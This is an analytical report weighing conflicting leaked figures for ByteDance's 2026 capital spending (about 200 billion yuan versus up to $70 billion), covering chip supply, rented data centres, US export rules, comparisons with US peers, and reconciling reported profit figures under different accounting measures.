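A purchasing manager might know how much the department had permission to buy, while someone in finance knew the most that executives were prepared to spend. Both could honestly give figures for "2026 capex" that differ by a factor of two. Another possibility is that each group of sources knew about only one region, with the SCMP's in China and Bloomberg's at headquarters level, but this explanation has the same problem with the 2025 figures as the China-only reading.

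Leaked figures for ByteDance's capital spending have differed before. In January 2025, the leaked figures for that year were $12 billion and $20.6 billion. Later leaks, of 150 billion yuan and $25 billion, were much closer to the larger number. One case proves little, but it is a small reason not to dismiss the $70 billion figure for 2026 just because it is surprising.

This explanation is almost impossible to refute, since any two leaks come from different people. Refuting it would take a source who knew both numbers and could say where each came from. One of the figures may also be wrong. A source can mishear a number in a meeting or remember a slide that someone later withdrew, and two sources can make the same mistake if they saw the same slide.

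### Did the plan rise during May?

ByteDance could have raised its plan between the two reports, as it had already done once since December. The Qualcomm agreement was a reason to budget more, because it gave ByteDance a large supply of chips that did not depend on Nvidia.

An increase from 200 billion to 400 billion yuan in 18 days would be hard to explain. The earlier increase of 40 billion yuan, a fifth of that size, came to light four and a half months after the December plan. Memory chip prices were rising, but not nearly fast enough to double the whole budget in that time.

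However, 9 and 27 May are only the dates of publication. The SCMP's sources may have been describing a plan that was already a month old, while Bloomberg's may have been describing a meeting held that week. If ByteDance reviews its spending every quarter, as Rallies reports, the plan for more than 200 billion yuan could have come out of a review in April, and the $70 billion could have been a proposal for the next one in July. This timetable would fit both reports, but there is little evidence that the reviews are quarterly.

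There is little sign that ByteDance adopted the higher figure. 凤凰网 still described the company as "considering" it in August, as did *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026), a report by the Shanghai business news organisation 第一财经, on 3 September. Both were probably reusing background from the May story. But journalists were talking to people close to ByteDance's finances all summer because of the loan, and a decision to more than double its capex would have been a bigger story than the loan. If ByteDance had made that decision in May, somebody would probably have reported it by September.

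A report giving the date when ByteDance dropped its 200 billion yuan plan would confirm that its planned spending had risen. A jump in ByteDance's orders from June onwards would be weaker evidence of an increase.

### A plan and a proposal

The simplest explanation is that ByteDance had a plan to spend somewhat more than 200 billion yuan and was discussing a much bigger one. Under this explanation, both newsrooms' reports are accurate.

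ByteDance seems to have budgeted like this before. The December plan set a base figure that could rise if the company gained unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200 chips. The $100 billion for 2027 was conditional too.

The reported range counts against reading 200 billion yuan as the base and $70 billion as the most ByteDance might spend. If executives had seen the figures that way, the range they were discussing should have started near 200 billion yuan. It started at 400 billion, double the plan, which suggests they were discussing replacing the plan.

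Nobody reported that the board had approved the SCMP figure, so it may not have been an agreed budget either. Both figures may have been proposals at different stages.

Several of the explanations could be true at once. Multiplying the SCMP figure by the 2025 ratio of 1.2 gives about 240 billion yuan, still 160 billion short of the bottom of Bloomberg's range. That shortfall is as large as the entire December plan. Prepayments or leases might account for some of it, but unless they were enormous, most of the gap was extra spending that people at ByteDance were seriously discussing, rather than a difference in how capex was defined.

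A budget document containing both numbers would confirm this. ByteDance's actual capital spending for 2026 would be weaker evidence, because a total of around $35 billion would suggest that the company never adopted the larger proposal but could also mean that it adopted the proposal and then could not get the chips.

### How others have treated the gap

Most outlets reported one figure or the other. GMT Eight reported both on 28 May, the day after Bloomberg's story. It called the $70 billion an "upper-bound figure" and said ByteDance had raised its plan to 200 billion yuan "even before" that. This is close to the plan-and-proposal reading, but it appears to be based only on the two news stories.

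The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026) calls it "unresolved" whether the $70 billion is a decision or a scenario, because sources differ. But it compares the $70 billion with the December plan of 160 billion yuan, which the SCMP's sources had said in May was out of date. This makes the gap look like a factor of three. It also describes the $70 billion as an amount "a year", whereas Bloomberg's sources gave it for 2026 only.

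The credit-rating agency Moody's used the larger figure. Crowdfund Insider writes that ByteDance "is planning" capex of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Moody's cited. Moody's was citing the press rather than giving its own estimate, so its use of the figure is not independent confirmation.

At first glance, Moody's forecast for the whole sector fits the $70 billion figure better than the lower one. According to Caixin Global, Moody's put the combined capex of the leading Chinese technology companies at about $65 billion for 2025 and forecast $140 billion to $165 billion for each of the next two years. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 131.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, an annual rate of about $78 billion. Adding $70 billion for ByteDance gives $148 billion, which is within Moody's range, while adding $29 billion gives only $107 billion.

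Another forecast makes this clue unreliable. According to Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, the American research firm Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies and expected their AI infrastructure capex to rise 103 per cent in 2026 to $139 billion, which implies about $68 billion in 2025. Both numbers are close to Moody's, but ByteDance isn't listed, so it cannot be among the 13. Moody's total could therefore include ByteDance at close to $70 billion, or leave it out and count a longer list of other companies.

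## Could ByteDance spend $70 billion in 2026, and what is known of its actual spending?

When Bloomberg Law published its report on 27 May 2026, seven months of the year remained. If ByteDance had been spending at the steady rate implied by the SCMP figure, it would have spent about $12 billion by the end of May and would have needed to spend more than $8 billion a month from then on to reach $70 billion. By comparison, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent less than $7 billion a month in the second quarter, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who put the three companies' capex at $20 billion for the quarter and call it the largest increase in the sector's history.

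A company can spend this fast if it can get the chips. Asia Tech Review puts Amazon's 2026 spending forecast at $200 billion, or nearly $17 billion a month. But ByteDance, unlike Amazon, mostly can't order Nvidia's best chips.

The December plan set aside 53 per cent of its money for AI processors. On the same split, $70 billion would include about $37 billion for processors. At $20,000 each, the reported price of an Nvidia H200, that would buy almost 1.9 million chips. The same share of the SCMP figure would buy about 780,000.

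### Nvidia's chips

ByteDance needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's previous-generation H200 chip. By May 2026 it had only Washington's, Feng reported. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Beijing was holding back partly to protect China's young chipmaking industry. No large H200 deliveries to ByteDance have been reported since May.

ByteDance's reported plan to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 depended on that permission. That is $14.7 billion at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, enough for about 735,000 H200s, but ByteDance expected to buy a test batch of only 20,000. Even if Beijing had agreed to everything and ByteDance had added the full 100 billion yuan to the SCMP figure, the total would have been 300 billion yuan, which is 100 billion below the bottom of Bloomberg's reported range.

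By the autumn the large Chinese companies were trying to buy a different Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500 graphics card. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders for more than three million of them. *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (杨, 2026) gives more details from the same story, including a list price of about $11,400 a card.

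The three companies' orders are worth more than the whole SCMP figure, but ByteDance can have paid very little of this money in 2026. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion, shared among the three companies. Many would arrive in 2027, when Nvidia expects to make at most three million for the whole world. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a weaker source, says Chinese companies expected to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027.

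The size of the orders may not even be a good guide to demand, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has every reason to inflate it. (Radar Digital values all Chinese orders for the card, more than six million, at $70 billion. The match with the Bloomberg figure is a coincidence.)

### Chinese chips

By May, ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, but Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of them.

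SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei, one of the leading Chinese suppliers, shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them, and a high proportion of the chips on each wafer do not work. At the H200's price, used here only for comparison, Huawei's entire 2025 output would have cost $16 billion. ByteDance would have needed more than twice that output to spend $37 billion on such chips. Huawei probably made more chips in 2026, but it seems unlikely that it could have made that many for one buyer.

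ByteDance also turned to smaller suppliers. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) cites two sources who said it had quietly bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, at a favourable price. It was also talking to a few other Chinese chipmakers. A week later, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) described a plan to buy at least 50,000 Iluvatar chips for inference, or running trained AI models. The two accounts differ on whether ByteDance had already bought the chips, and neither gives a price. Even at $20,000 each, which is surely too high, 50,000 chips would cost only $1 billion.

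ByteDance would need dozens of orders of that size to reach $37 billion, and Liu questions whether the smaller firms can deliver at scale.

All of these suppliers are affected by a shortage of substrates, the small layered boards that connect finished chips to the rest of the machine. Wang (2026) reports in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that Huawei's chip arm, the Chinese chip designer Hygon, and ByteDance were all competing for substrates in September, and that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. That is half the SCMP figure for a single component, so the sum may include more than substrates. Still, planning purchases four years ahead suggests that ByteDance didn't expect the shortage to end soon.

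### The Qualcomm order and ByteDance's own chips

At the end of April, Qualcomm announced that it had won a "hyperscaler", a company with very large data centres, as a customer for AI chips. Qualcomm's share price rose 20 per cent. A month later Bloomberg identified the customer as ByteDance. The chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), designed for a narrow set of tasks, in this case running ByteDance's AI agents.

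GMT Eight gives no price and no quantity beyond "millions", so the value of the order is almost entirely unknown. Two million chips would cost $10 billion at $5,000 each, or $30 billion at $15,000 each. At $30 billion, the order would be the biggest item in any version of ByteDance's budget.

The timing is a bigger obstacle to counting it towards 2026. Asia Tech Review says the two companies are developing the chips together, and a custom chip usually takes well over a year to go from agreement to mass production. Unless the design was already far advanced in April, ByteDance would spend most of the money in 2027 or later. Qualcomm also made its announcement before the SCMP published its figure on 9 May, so the SCMP's sources may already have included whatever ByteDance expected to pay Qualcomm in 2026.

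ByteDance is also designing its own chips. Liu and Osawa, in *China’s ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq*, cite three people with knowledge of a chip that is meant to run AI models cheaply and is similar in structure to those of the American designer Groq. ByteDance is working with InnoStar, a Chinese start-up, to build its memory technology into the chip. Design costs are mostly engineers' salaries, which are small next to the sums discussed here. The large costs come when a factory starts making the chip in volume.

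### Memory prices

Memory is the only item that could raise ByteDance's spending even if the company received no additional servers. Every AI server needs a lot of memory, and one of the SCMP's sources gave its rising price as a reason for the higher plan.

Nobody has published memory's share of ByteDance's budget. If, for example, it was a quarter of the December plan, or 40 billion yuan, a doubling of memory prices would add 40 billion and take the plan to 200 billion. The entire increase in the SCMP report would then cover higher memory prices rather than additional equipment. For higher memory prices alone to take the plan to $70 billion, memory would have to cost nine times as much as before.

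### Rented data centres

ByteDance has less trouble finding buildings. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, after tracking more than 1,000 facilities and identifying their tenants. Their estimate is detailed, but it is an outside reconstruction.

ByteDance was renting more data-centre space in 2026. 凤凰网 reports a 500-megawatt agreement with Vnet, a US-listed Chinese data-centre landlord, and says ByteDance is also a customer of another landlord, ChinData, near Datong. It also cites a September SCMP report that ByteDance was in talks with landlords in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, about another 5 to 6 gigawatts. That would more than double the capacity it occupies in China. ByteDance set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and Zhongwei, in north-west China, on 21 July, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Each has capital of a little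 over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) and is registered to let commercial property.

Landlords can also build data centers quickly. Everlyn and colleagues write that China routinely completes 100-megawatt facilities in under a year, and that many existing ones have empty space. By a rough calculation, 1.9 million H200s would need 2.6 gigawatts, including the rest of each server and cooling. ByteDance might not have found that much capacity in one year, but it would have run short of chips first.

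Because ByteDance rents the buildings, their cost mostly appears in other companies' capex. For example, if a building costs $4 million per megawatt, Vnet, one of ByteDance's landlords, would record $2 billion of capex for ByteDance's 500 megawatts.

ByteDance rents nearly all its data centre space in China, which makes $70 billion harder to reach. A company that builds its own data centres can spend much of its budget on land, concrete and transformers, but ByteDance would have to spend most of the money on servers and chips, which it has trouble buying. If the Bloomberg figure counts long leases as purchases, however, renting makes $70 billion easier to reach, because a few gigawatts of new leases could raise the total quickly.

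American companies also rent heavily. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) cites a Moody's estimate that six of them have about $1.2 trillion in data-centre lease commitments, including more than $820 billion for leases that have not started. ByteDance does not publish a comparable total.

### Projects abroad and the November rule

Some of ByteDance's overseas projects have price tags large enough to make $70 billion look easy. Most of these totals come without a period.

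| Project | Reported size | What is known of its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | $25 billion | Reported in May, with no end date |
| Ceará, Brazil, existing project | $10 billion, 300 megawatts | Under construction in November |
| Ceará, Brazil, second phase | Larger than the existing project | Under consideration in November |
| Finland, additional data centre | $1.2 billion | Reported in May, with no end date |

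The three sums total about $36 billion. If ByteDance paid all of it evenly over five years, the projects would account for about $7 billion of its 2026 capex. The true amount may be well below that, because construction usually starts slowly and the servers, the most expensive part, are installed last.

ByteDance also may not be the one paying. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) says the company was looking for developers to build the second phase in Brazil. If a developer owns the building, the building's cost is the developer's capex. The existing project's $10 billion works out to $33 million a megawatt, a few times the normal cost of a building with power and cooling, so that total probably includes servers. 凤凰网, which gives the $10 billion figure, doesn't say how ByteDance and its partners divide it.

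Elsewhere, ByteDance rents data centre space, as the main tenant of a Bridge site in Johor, Malaysia, and from Green Mountain in Norway. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese cloud companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. (ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) gives 4 gigawatts as the present level, which seems to be a misreading.) The forecast leaves out the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that these companies rent from Western cloud providers. Morales traced a small example of such rentals, more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, to a data centre in Norway.

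Chinese companies could do this because US export rules covered shipments of chips but not access to them over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers also face additional licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. ByteDance has projects or suppliers in at least four of those five countries.

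Reports conflict on when the rule takes effect. Tang writes that it took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect in 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it an interim final rule, which a US agency can bring into force before considering public comments. Both dates could be right if the rule applied immediately but gave companies 90 days to comply with parts of it.

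Either way, the rule came too late to change ByteDance's 2026 spending much. It could matter a great deal in 2027, when the data centres in Thailand and Brazil will need chips. It might even raise ByteDance's capex, if the company has to buy Chinese chips instead of renting American ones.

### How other companies compare

The table compares capex with revenue, using 2025 revenue for the 2026 plans because 2026 isn't over. The revenue figures are rounded, and Microsoft appears only in the combined total.

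| Company and period | Capex ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2025 | 12 | 110 | 11% |
| Alibaba, year to March 2026 | 19 | 150 | 12% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 25 | 200 | 13% |
| Amazon, 2025 | more than 130 | 717 | 18% |
| ByteDance, 2026, the SCMP figure | more than 29 | 200 | 15% |
| ByteDance, 2026, the Bloomberg figure | up to 70 | 200 | 35% |
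| Amazon, 2026 forecast | 200 | 717 | 28% |
| Alphabet, 2026 forecast | 185 | 403 | 46% |
| Meta, 2026 forecast | 115 to 135 | 201 | 57% to 67% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | about 725 | 1,600 | 45% |

In 2025 ByteDance's capital spending was about the same share of revenue as its Chinese rivals'. The $29 billion plan reported by the SCMP would hardly change that share. ByteDance took in about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, so its full-year revenue should be at least $240 billion, and $29 billion is 12 per cent of that. On this view, the planned spending mostly rose in line with the company's growth.

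The Bloomberg figure would be about 29 per cent of the same revenue, more than twice the share in 2025. That would put ByteDance within the range of the American companies but still well below Meta, whose 2025 revenue was almost the same. $70 billion is therefore not an absurd amount for a company of ByteDance's size to consider, though ByteDance may not be able to buy the chips that Meta can.

ByteDance's Chinese rivals also stepped up their investment in 2026. BOFIT (2026), a weekly review from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Tencent's investment nearly tripled in the second quarter, to 53 billion yuan. Four quarters at that rate would come to 212 billion yuan, slightly more than the minimum the SCMP gave for ByteDance. Alibaba's capex had already risen from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the year to March.

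Forecasts for the whole Chinese sector rose too. In 2025 Goldman Sachs expected the top Chinese internet companies to invest a combined total of more than $70 billion in 2026, coincidentally the same amount that Bloomberg later reported for ByteDance alone. By May the SCMP was reporting a forecast of about $105 billion for Chinese cloud providers, according to GMT Eight. If that included $70 billion for ByteDance, it would have left about $35 billion for all the others for the year, but Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion in the second quarter alone. So the forecast either excluded ByteDance or assumed an amount much closer to the SCMP's figure for the company.

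The Rhodium Group's forecast of $139 billion (932 billion yuan) for 2026 covers 13 listed companies and excludes ByteDance. Adding ByteDance would bring the total to about $168 billion with the SCMP figure or $209 billion with the Bloomberg figure. These totals could count some spending twice if the 13 companies, which Stan does not name, include landlords such as Vnet, because part of the landlords' capex pays for buildings that ByteDance rents.

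### What ByteDance actually spent

No one has published a figure for ByteDance's actual capex in any part of 2026. The only evidence is remarks by outsiders and a few reports about the company's plans.

The most useful remark is from Everlyn and colleagues, who write that the $20 billion total for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the second quarter omits "the largest spender of all, ByteDance". Taken literally, this means ByteDance spent more in the quarter than any of the three. Together, the three companies spent 131.9 billion yuan. Tencent spent about 53 billion of that, leaving about 79 billion for Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba is much larger than Baidu and may well have spent 60 to 70 billion.

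ByteDance would then have spent more than $9 billion or $10 billion in three months, an annual rate of at least $35 billion to $41 billion. That is above the SCMP's minimum and would fit a plan that had grown somewhat since May. The rate is also a minimum, so it does not rule out $70 billion. But the estimate is uncertain because it relies on one sentence. Everlyn and colleagues track buildings and leases, and may have called ByteDance the largest spender because it occupies the most space, without having an estimate of its capex.

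Suppliers' statements add little to what is known of ByteDance's actual spending. Qualcomm announced an order without a price, and the papers from Nscale, the British firm behind the Norwegian chips, concern rented computing. GDS and Vnet, the two landlords with US listings, signed 1.3 gigawatts of large orders in the first half of 2026, but these are also for rented capacity. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the pair won barely a third of what ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered since 2024.

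Reports of ByteDance's plans remained tentative for most of the year. As late as September, 丁 wrote that the company was considering spending $70 billion. On 11 November, IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026) reported that its core plans included investing up to $70 billion. A day later, 观点网's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) put the sum in its headline and attributed it to people familiar with the matter.

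Both articles trace back to a Bloomberg report about a recent meeting at which ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, spoke to its AI staff. IT之家 credits Bloomberg, and 观点网 gives the same details without crediting it. The two articles should therefore count as one source, Bloomberg, which also reported the $70 billion figure in May.

The November wording is firmer, because a company's "core plans" sound more settled than a discussion. But neither summary attributes the figure to Zhang or gives the year or years it covers. Zhang told the staff that ByteDance would need until at least 2029 or 2030 to compete with the leading American AI companies, and a strategy with that horizon could easily include a sum spread over several years. A likelier explanation is that Bloomberg, which had used the $70 billion as background in earlier stories, may simply have repeated it without the words "this year".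 Actual spending near $70 billion would have been much bigger news than the meeting, if the reporter had known of it with seven weeks of 2026 left.

ByteDance's results are consistent with its spending plans but don't show how much it spent. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* cites three people with knowledge of the results, who said net profit slipped in the first half of 2026 as the company increased its investment in AI. Servers bought in those months would have reduced that profit only by their first few months of depreciation, so even a very large purchase could have had little effect on it.

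## How much profit does ByteDance make?

Leaked figures for ByteDance's net profit in 2025 range from less than $10 billion to about $50 billion. Much of the disagreement probably comes from sources measuring profit differently.

### The $50 billion and the $42 billion

The $50 billion figure began as a forecast. On 19 December 2025 Bloomberg Law reported that ByteDance was "on track" to make roughly that much in 2025, after net income of about $40 billion in the first nine months. The company had already beaten its internal target for the year. "Net income" means net profit, so Bloomberg's sources do not seem to have meant operating profit, which excludes tax and most financial gains and losses.

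By May 2026, Bloomberg Law's capex story was reporting the forecast as a result, without specifying the measure of profit. Its sources may have seen the final accounts by then, or they may have been repeating the December number.

The Information's sources gave a lower figure in September 2026. According to 董, they put 2025 net profit at $42 billion, up 27 per cent, on revenue of about $200 billion, up 29 per cent. Those growth rates imply a 2024 profit of $33 billion on revenue of $155 billion, a net profit margin (net profit as a share of revenue) of 21 per cent. The Information had reported the same margin for 2024, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

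The revenue figure also agrees with separate Chinese reports from April 2026, which put growth at about 20 per cent in China and nearly 50 per cent abroad. Overseas business brought in a quarter of 2024 revenue, so total revenue should have grown by about 27 per cent, to $197 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates only $186 billion. It cites the same regional growth rates, but $186 billion would mean total growth of only 20 per cent, which is too low if overseas revenue rose by nearly half.

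A profit forecast made twelve days before the end of the year should not be off by $8 billion, so Bloomberg's sources and The Information's were probably using different measures. This can be checked against the results for the first half of 2026, when profit was about $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier. Profit in the first half of 2025 must therefore have been between $20 billion and $22 billion. If Bloomberg's figure of $40 billion for the first nine months of 2025 used the same measure, ByteDance made at least $18 billion in the third quarter and about $2 billion in the fourth. None of the reports describes anything that could have caused such a drop.

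Tax could explain the difference. If Bloomberg's figures were before tax and the tax rate was 16 per cent, $50 billion would become $42 billion. ByteDance would then have made $12 billion to $13 billion after tax in the third quarter and about $8 billion in the fourth, which is much more believable. But Bloomberg wrote "net income", which normally means profit after tax. Its sources might instead have left out the cost of employees' shares and options. Without the accounts, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

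### The reported fall of more than 70 per cent

The lowest figure comes from the Chinese business press. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, reported for Yicai on 20 April that net profit fell by more than 70 per cent in 2025. Yang, in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, reported the same for Jiemian, another Chinese news service. Each cited one unnamed person and blamed heavy AI spending in the second half of the year. Their growth figures are nearly identical, so they may have spoken to the same person.

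Neither reporter's source gave the profit in dollars. Lv calculated it at about $9 billion by applying the fall to a 2024 profit of $33 billion.

AI spending cannot explain a fall that large. Revenue rose by about $45 billion in 2025, so costs would have had to rise by about $68 billion for profit to drop from $33 billion to $10 billion. ByteDance's capex for 2025 was about $25 billion, and most of that would reduce profit only in later years. Sacra tries to reconcile the reports by suggesting that AI spending late in the year wiped out much of the $40 billion profit ByteDance had made by September. That would require a loss of about $30 billion in the fourth quarter.

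Li Liang, the Douyin vice-president, offered a better explanation. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports that he attributed the fall in profit "mainly" to changes in preferred stock and option costs, which did not reflect the company's operations. The Standard reports that he gave less weight to accounting and more to investment in new businesses, but in both versions profit grew excluding the accounting items.

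Li also said the operating margin had slipped in the second half because Douyin's e-commerce business was growing more slowly and ByteDance was investing more in new businesses. Caixin describes the dip as slight. Li had an interest in making the results look better, but he is the only named person from the company to have discussed them, and he did not dispute that profit under IFRS had fallen sharply.

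### How a successful year can reduce profit

IFRS may require a company to treat preferred shares as debt, which could produce a 70 per cent fall. For example, suppose investors hold preferred shares equal to a fifth of a company worth $50 billion at the start of the first year.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value at the end of the year | 55 | 79 |
| Value of the preferred shares | 11 | 15.8 |
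| Profit from the business | 5 | 6 |
| Increase in the value of the preferred shares | 1 | 4.8 |
| **Net profit under IFRS** | 4 | 1.2 |

The business earns 20 per cent more in the second year, but reported profit falls by 70 per cent because investors have become more optimistic about the company. If the company lists on a stock exchange, its preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares and the debt disappears.

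This has happened at ByteDance before, on a larger scale. *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, describes a financial report that ByteDance sent to its employees in August 2022. The company had a net loss of $84.9 billion in 2021 but an operating loss of only $7.15 billion. Changes in the market value of convertible securities, which investors can exchange for shares, accounted for $75.6 billion of the net loss. In the first quarter of 2022, ByteDance made an operating profit but had a net loss of $4.7 billion.

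Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* puts the company's cash at about $34.1 billion at the end of 2021, which would be hard to square with a real loss of $85 billion. Pandaily also notes that the Chinese internet companies Meituan and Kuaishou showed large losses in their prospectuses for similar reasons. (It says that ByteDance's revaluation charge had decreased since 2020, but the Journal reported a 76 per cent increase.)

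If profit without these items was $42 billion in 2025 and IFRS profit was $9 billion, the items came to $33 billion, less than half the 2021 charge. But Lv's $9 billion figure is uncertain. He started from a 2024 profit of $33 billion, which matches The Information's figures. If those figures exclude changes in the value of preferred shares, ByteDance's IFRS profit for 2024 was different, and a 70 per cent fall from it would not give $9 billion.

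The charge also depends on which valuation the company uses. 董 cites an estimate from CapLight, which tracks sales of private companies' shares, that ByteDance was worth $630 billion in September 2026. Two months later ByteDance proposed its buyback at a valuation of $400 billion. If preferred shares made up half of the company, the choice between these valuations would change the year's profit by $115 billion. An IFRS profit figure that includes this charge is therefore almost useless for judging how much ByteDance can spend.

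Options are a harder case because paying staff in shares uses no cash at first but is still a cost to the owners, and ByteDance spends cash when it buys the shares back. Kuaishou, Douyin's listed rival, publishes an adjusted result that excludes share-based pay and changes in the value of preferred shares and investments. If The Information's figures leave out the same items, $42 billion somewhat overstates what ByteDance's business earns.

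### The first half of 2026

ByteDance made a net profit of about $20 billion on revenue of about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the three people who spoke to The Information. Revenue rose about 30 per cent. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) credits TikTok's advertising and e-commerce abroad with much of the growth.

ByteDance's net profit margin was 16.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, down from 26 per cent in 2023 and 21 per cent in 2024, according to *字节跳动被曝上半年因AI投资致净利同比下滑 净利润率降至16.7%* (2026), 东方财富网's reprint of an article from the Shanghai news site The Paper. The article gives no figure for 2025, so the table fills in that year using The Information's totals and growth rates. Except for the 2023 and 2024 margins, the figures for 2023, 2024 and the two halves of 2025 are calculated from rounded numbers.

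| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Net profit ($ billion) | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120 | 31 | 26% |
| 2024 | 155 | 33 | 21% |
| 2025 | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | 92 | 20 to 22 | 22% to 24% |
| Second half of 2025 | 108 | 20 to 22 | 19% to 20% |
| First half of 2026 | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |

The margin for 2025 as a whole was the same as for 2024, but it fell during the year. This is consistent with Li's account of a weaker second half and with Chinese reports that AI spending rose sharply in those months, but not with a collapse in the underlying business.

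ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about the same as in all of 2023, but its profit was $20 billion, compared with $31 billion in 2023. ByteDance did not respond to the report, according to 东方财富网.

### How AI spending lowers profit

If ByteDance had kept its profit margin from the first half of 2025, it would have made $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026, which is $6 billion to $9 billion more than it did. The Information's sources linked the drop in profit to AI investment.

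Capex reduces profit most directly through depreciation on servers, but this builds up slowly. This estimate assumes that ByteDance spent $25 billion on equipment in 2025 and was spending at the rate of the SCMP figure in 2026, evenly through each year, and that all the equipment lasts five years. Depreciation on the 2025 purchases would have been about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2025, when ByteDance was still buying the equipment, and $2.5 billion in the first half of 2026. New purchases in 2026 would have added $0.7 billion. Altogether, depreciation would have risen by about $2.6 billion between the two half-years, at most two-fifths of the shortfall.

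If ByteDance had instead spent at the rate of the Bloomberg figure, the new purchases would have added about $1.8 billion. Half-year profit would differ by only about $1 billion between the two spending rates, and the rounding in "about $20 billion" could obscure most of that difference. Readers therefore can't tell from the profit figure which plan ByteDance was following.

The difference would be much clearer in 2027, when a full year's depreciation on the 2026 purchases would be about $6 billion using the SCMP figure and $14 billion using the Bloomberg figure.

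Rent affects profit sooner, because ByteDance pays for a data centre hall from the start of the lease, even if half the racks are empty. If landlords charged $1 million a year for each megawatt, for example, the nearly 5 gigawatts that ByteDance occupies in China would cost almost $5 billion a year, and each new gigawatt would add $1 billion. Under IFRS, much of this cost may appear as depreciation even though ByteDance doesn't own the buildings. Kuaishou lists "depreciation of right-of-use assets", meaning leased property and equipment, separately from depreciation on assets it owns.

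Research spending, including much of the cost of experiments and training runs, generally reduces profit immediately. ByteDance spent $14.6 billion, or 24 per cent of its revenue, on research and development in 2021, according to Fox Business. The leaks about 2025 and 2026 contain no newer total. Caixin Global reported a figure of 25 billion yuan for models, recruitment and research. If ByteDance deducted that amount from profit evenly over 2026, profit would be about $1.8 billion lower in each half of the year.

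AI products also cost money to run. Every answer from Doubao uses electricity and server time, and most users pay nothing. 董 reports that ByteDance launched Doubao Work, a paid version for office workers, in June 2026. It can therefore have contributed very little to first-half revenue.

Some of the shortfall is probably unrelated to AI. TikTok was recruiting established brands to its American online shop, and this kind of expansion usually loses money at first. Douyin's e-commerce growth had already slowed in 2025. In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80 per cent of TikTok's US data security business to a joint venture, but kept the part that earns the app's revenue. In April The Standard relayed a mainland report forecasting that the venture would put pressure on the net margin in the short term. The description "weighed down by AI spending" is plausible, but nobody has published a breakdown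 showing how much of the shortfall AI caused.

### Which figure to use

The Information's profit figures, $42 billion for 2025 and $20 billion for the first half of 2026, are the best basis for judging what ByteDance can afford. They come from the same newsroom, agree with earlier reports on revenue and margins, and are consistent with Li's public statements. They also seem to exclude the revaluation of preferred shares, which uses no cash.

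Doubling the first-half profit gives about $40 billion for 2026. Revenue is usually higher in the second half of the year, but so is depreciation when a company keeps buying servers, and in 2025 the two halves produced about the same profit. A range of $35 billion to $45 billion seems reasonable, though it is a judgement based on leaks rather than a statistical estimate. Profit could be above that range if Bloomberg's higher figure for 2025 was after tax and all other costs, or below it if The Information's figures leave out a large expense for staff shares.

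No profit or revenue figures for the third quarter of 2026 appear to have leaked by early December. The nine-month figure for 2025 came out on 19 December, so a similar leak may still come by year-end.

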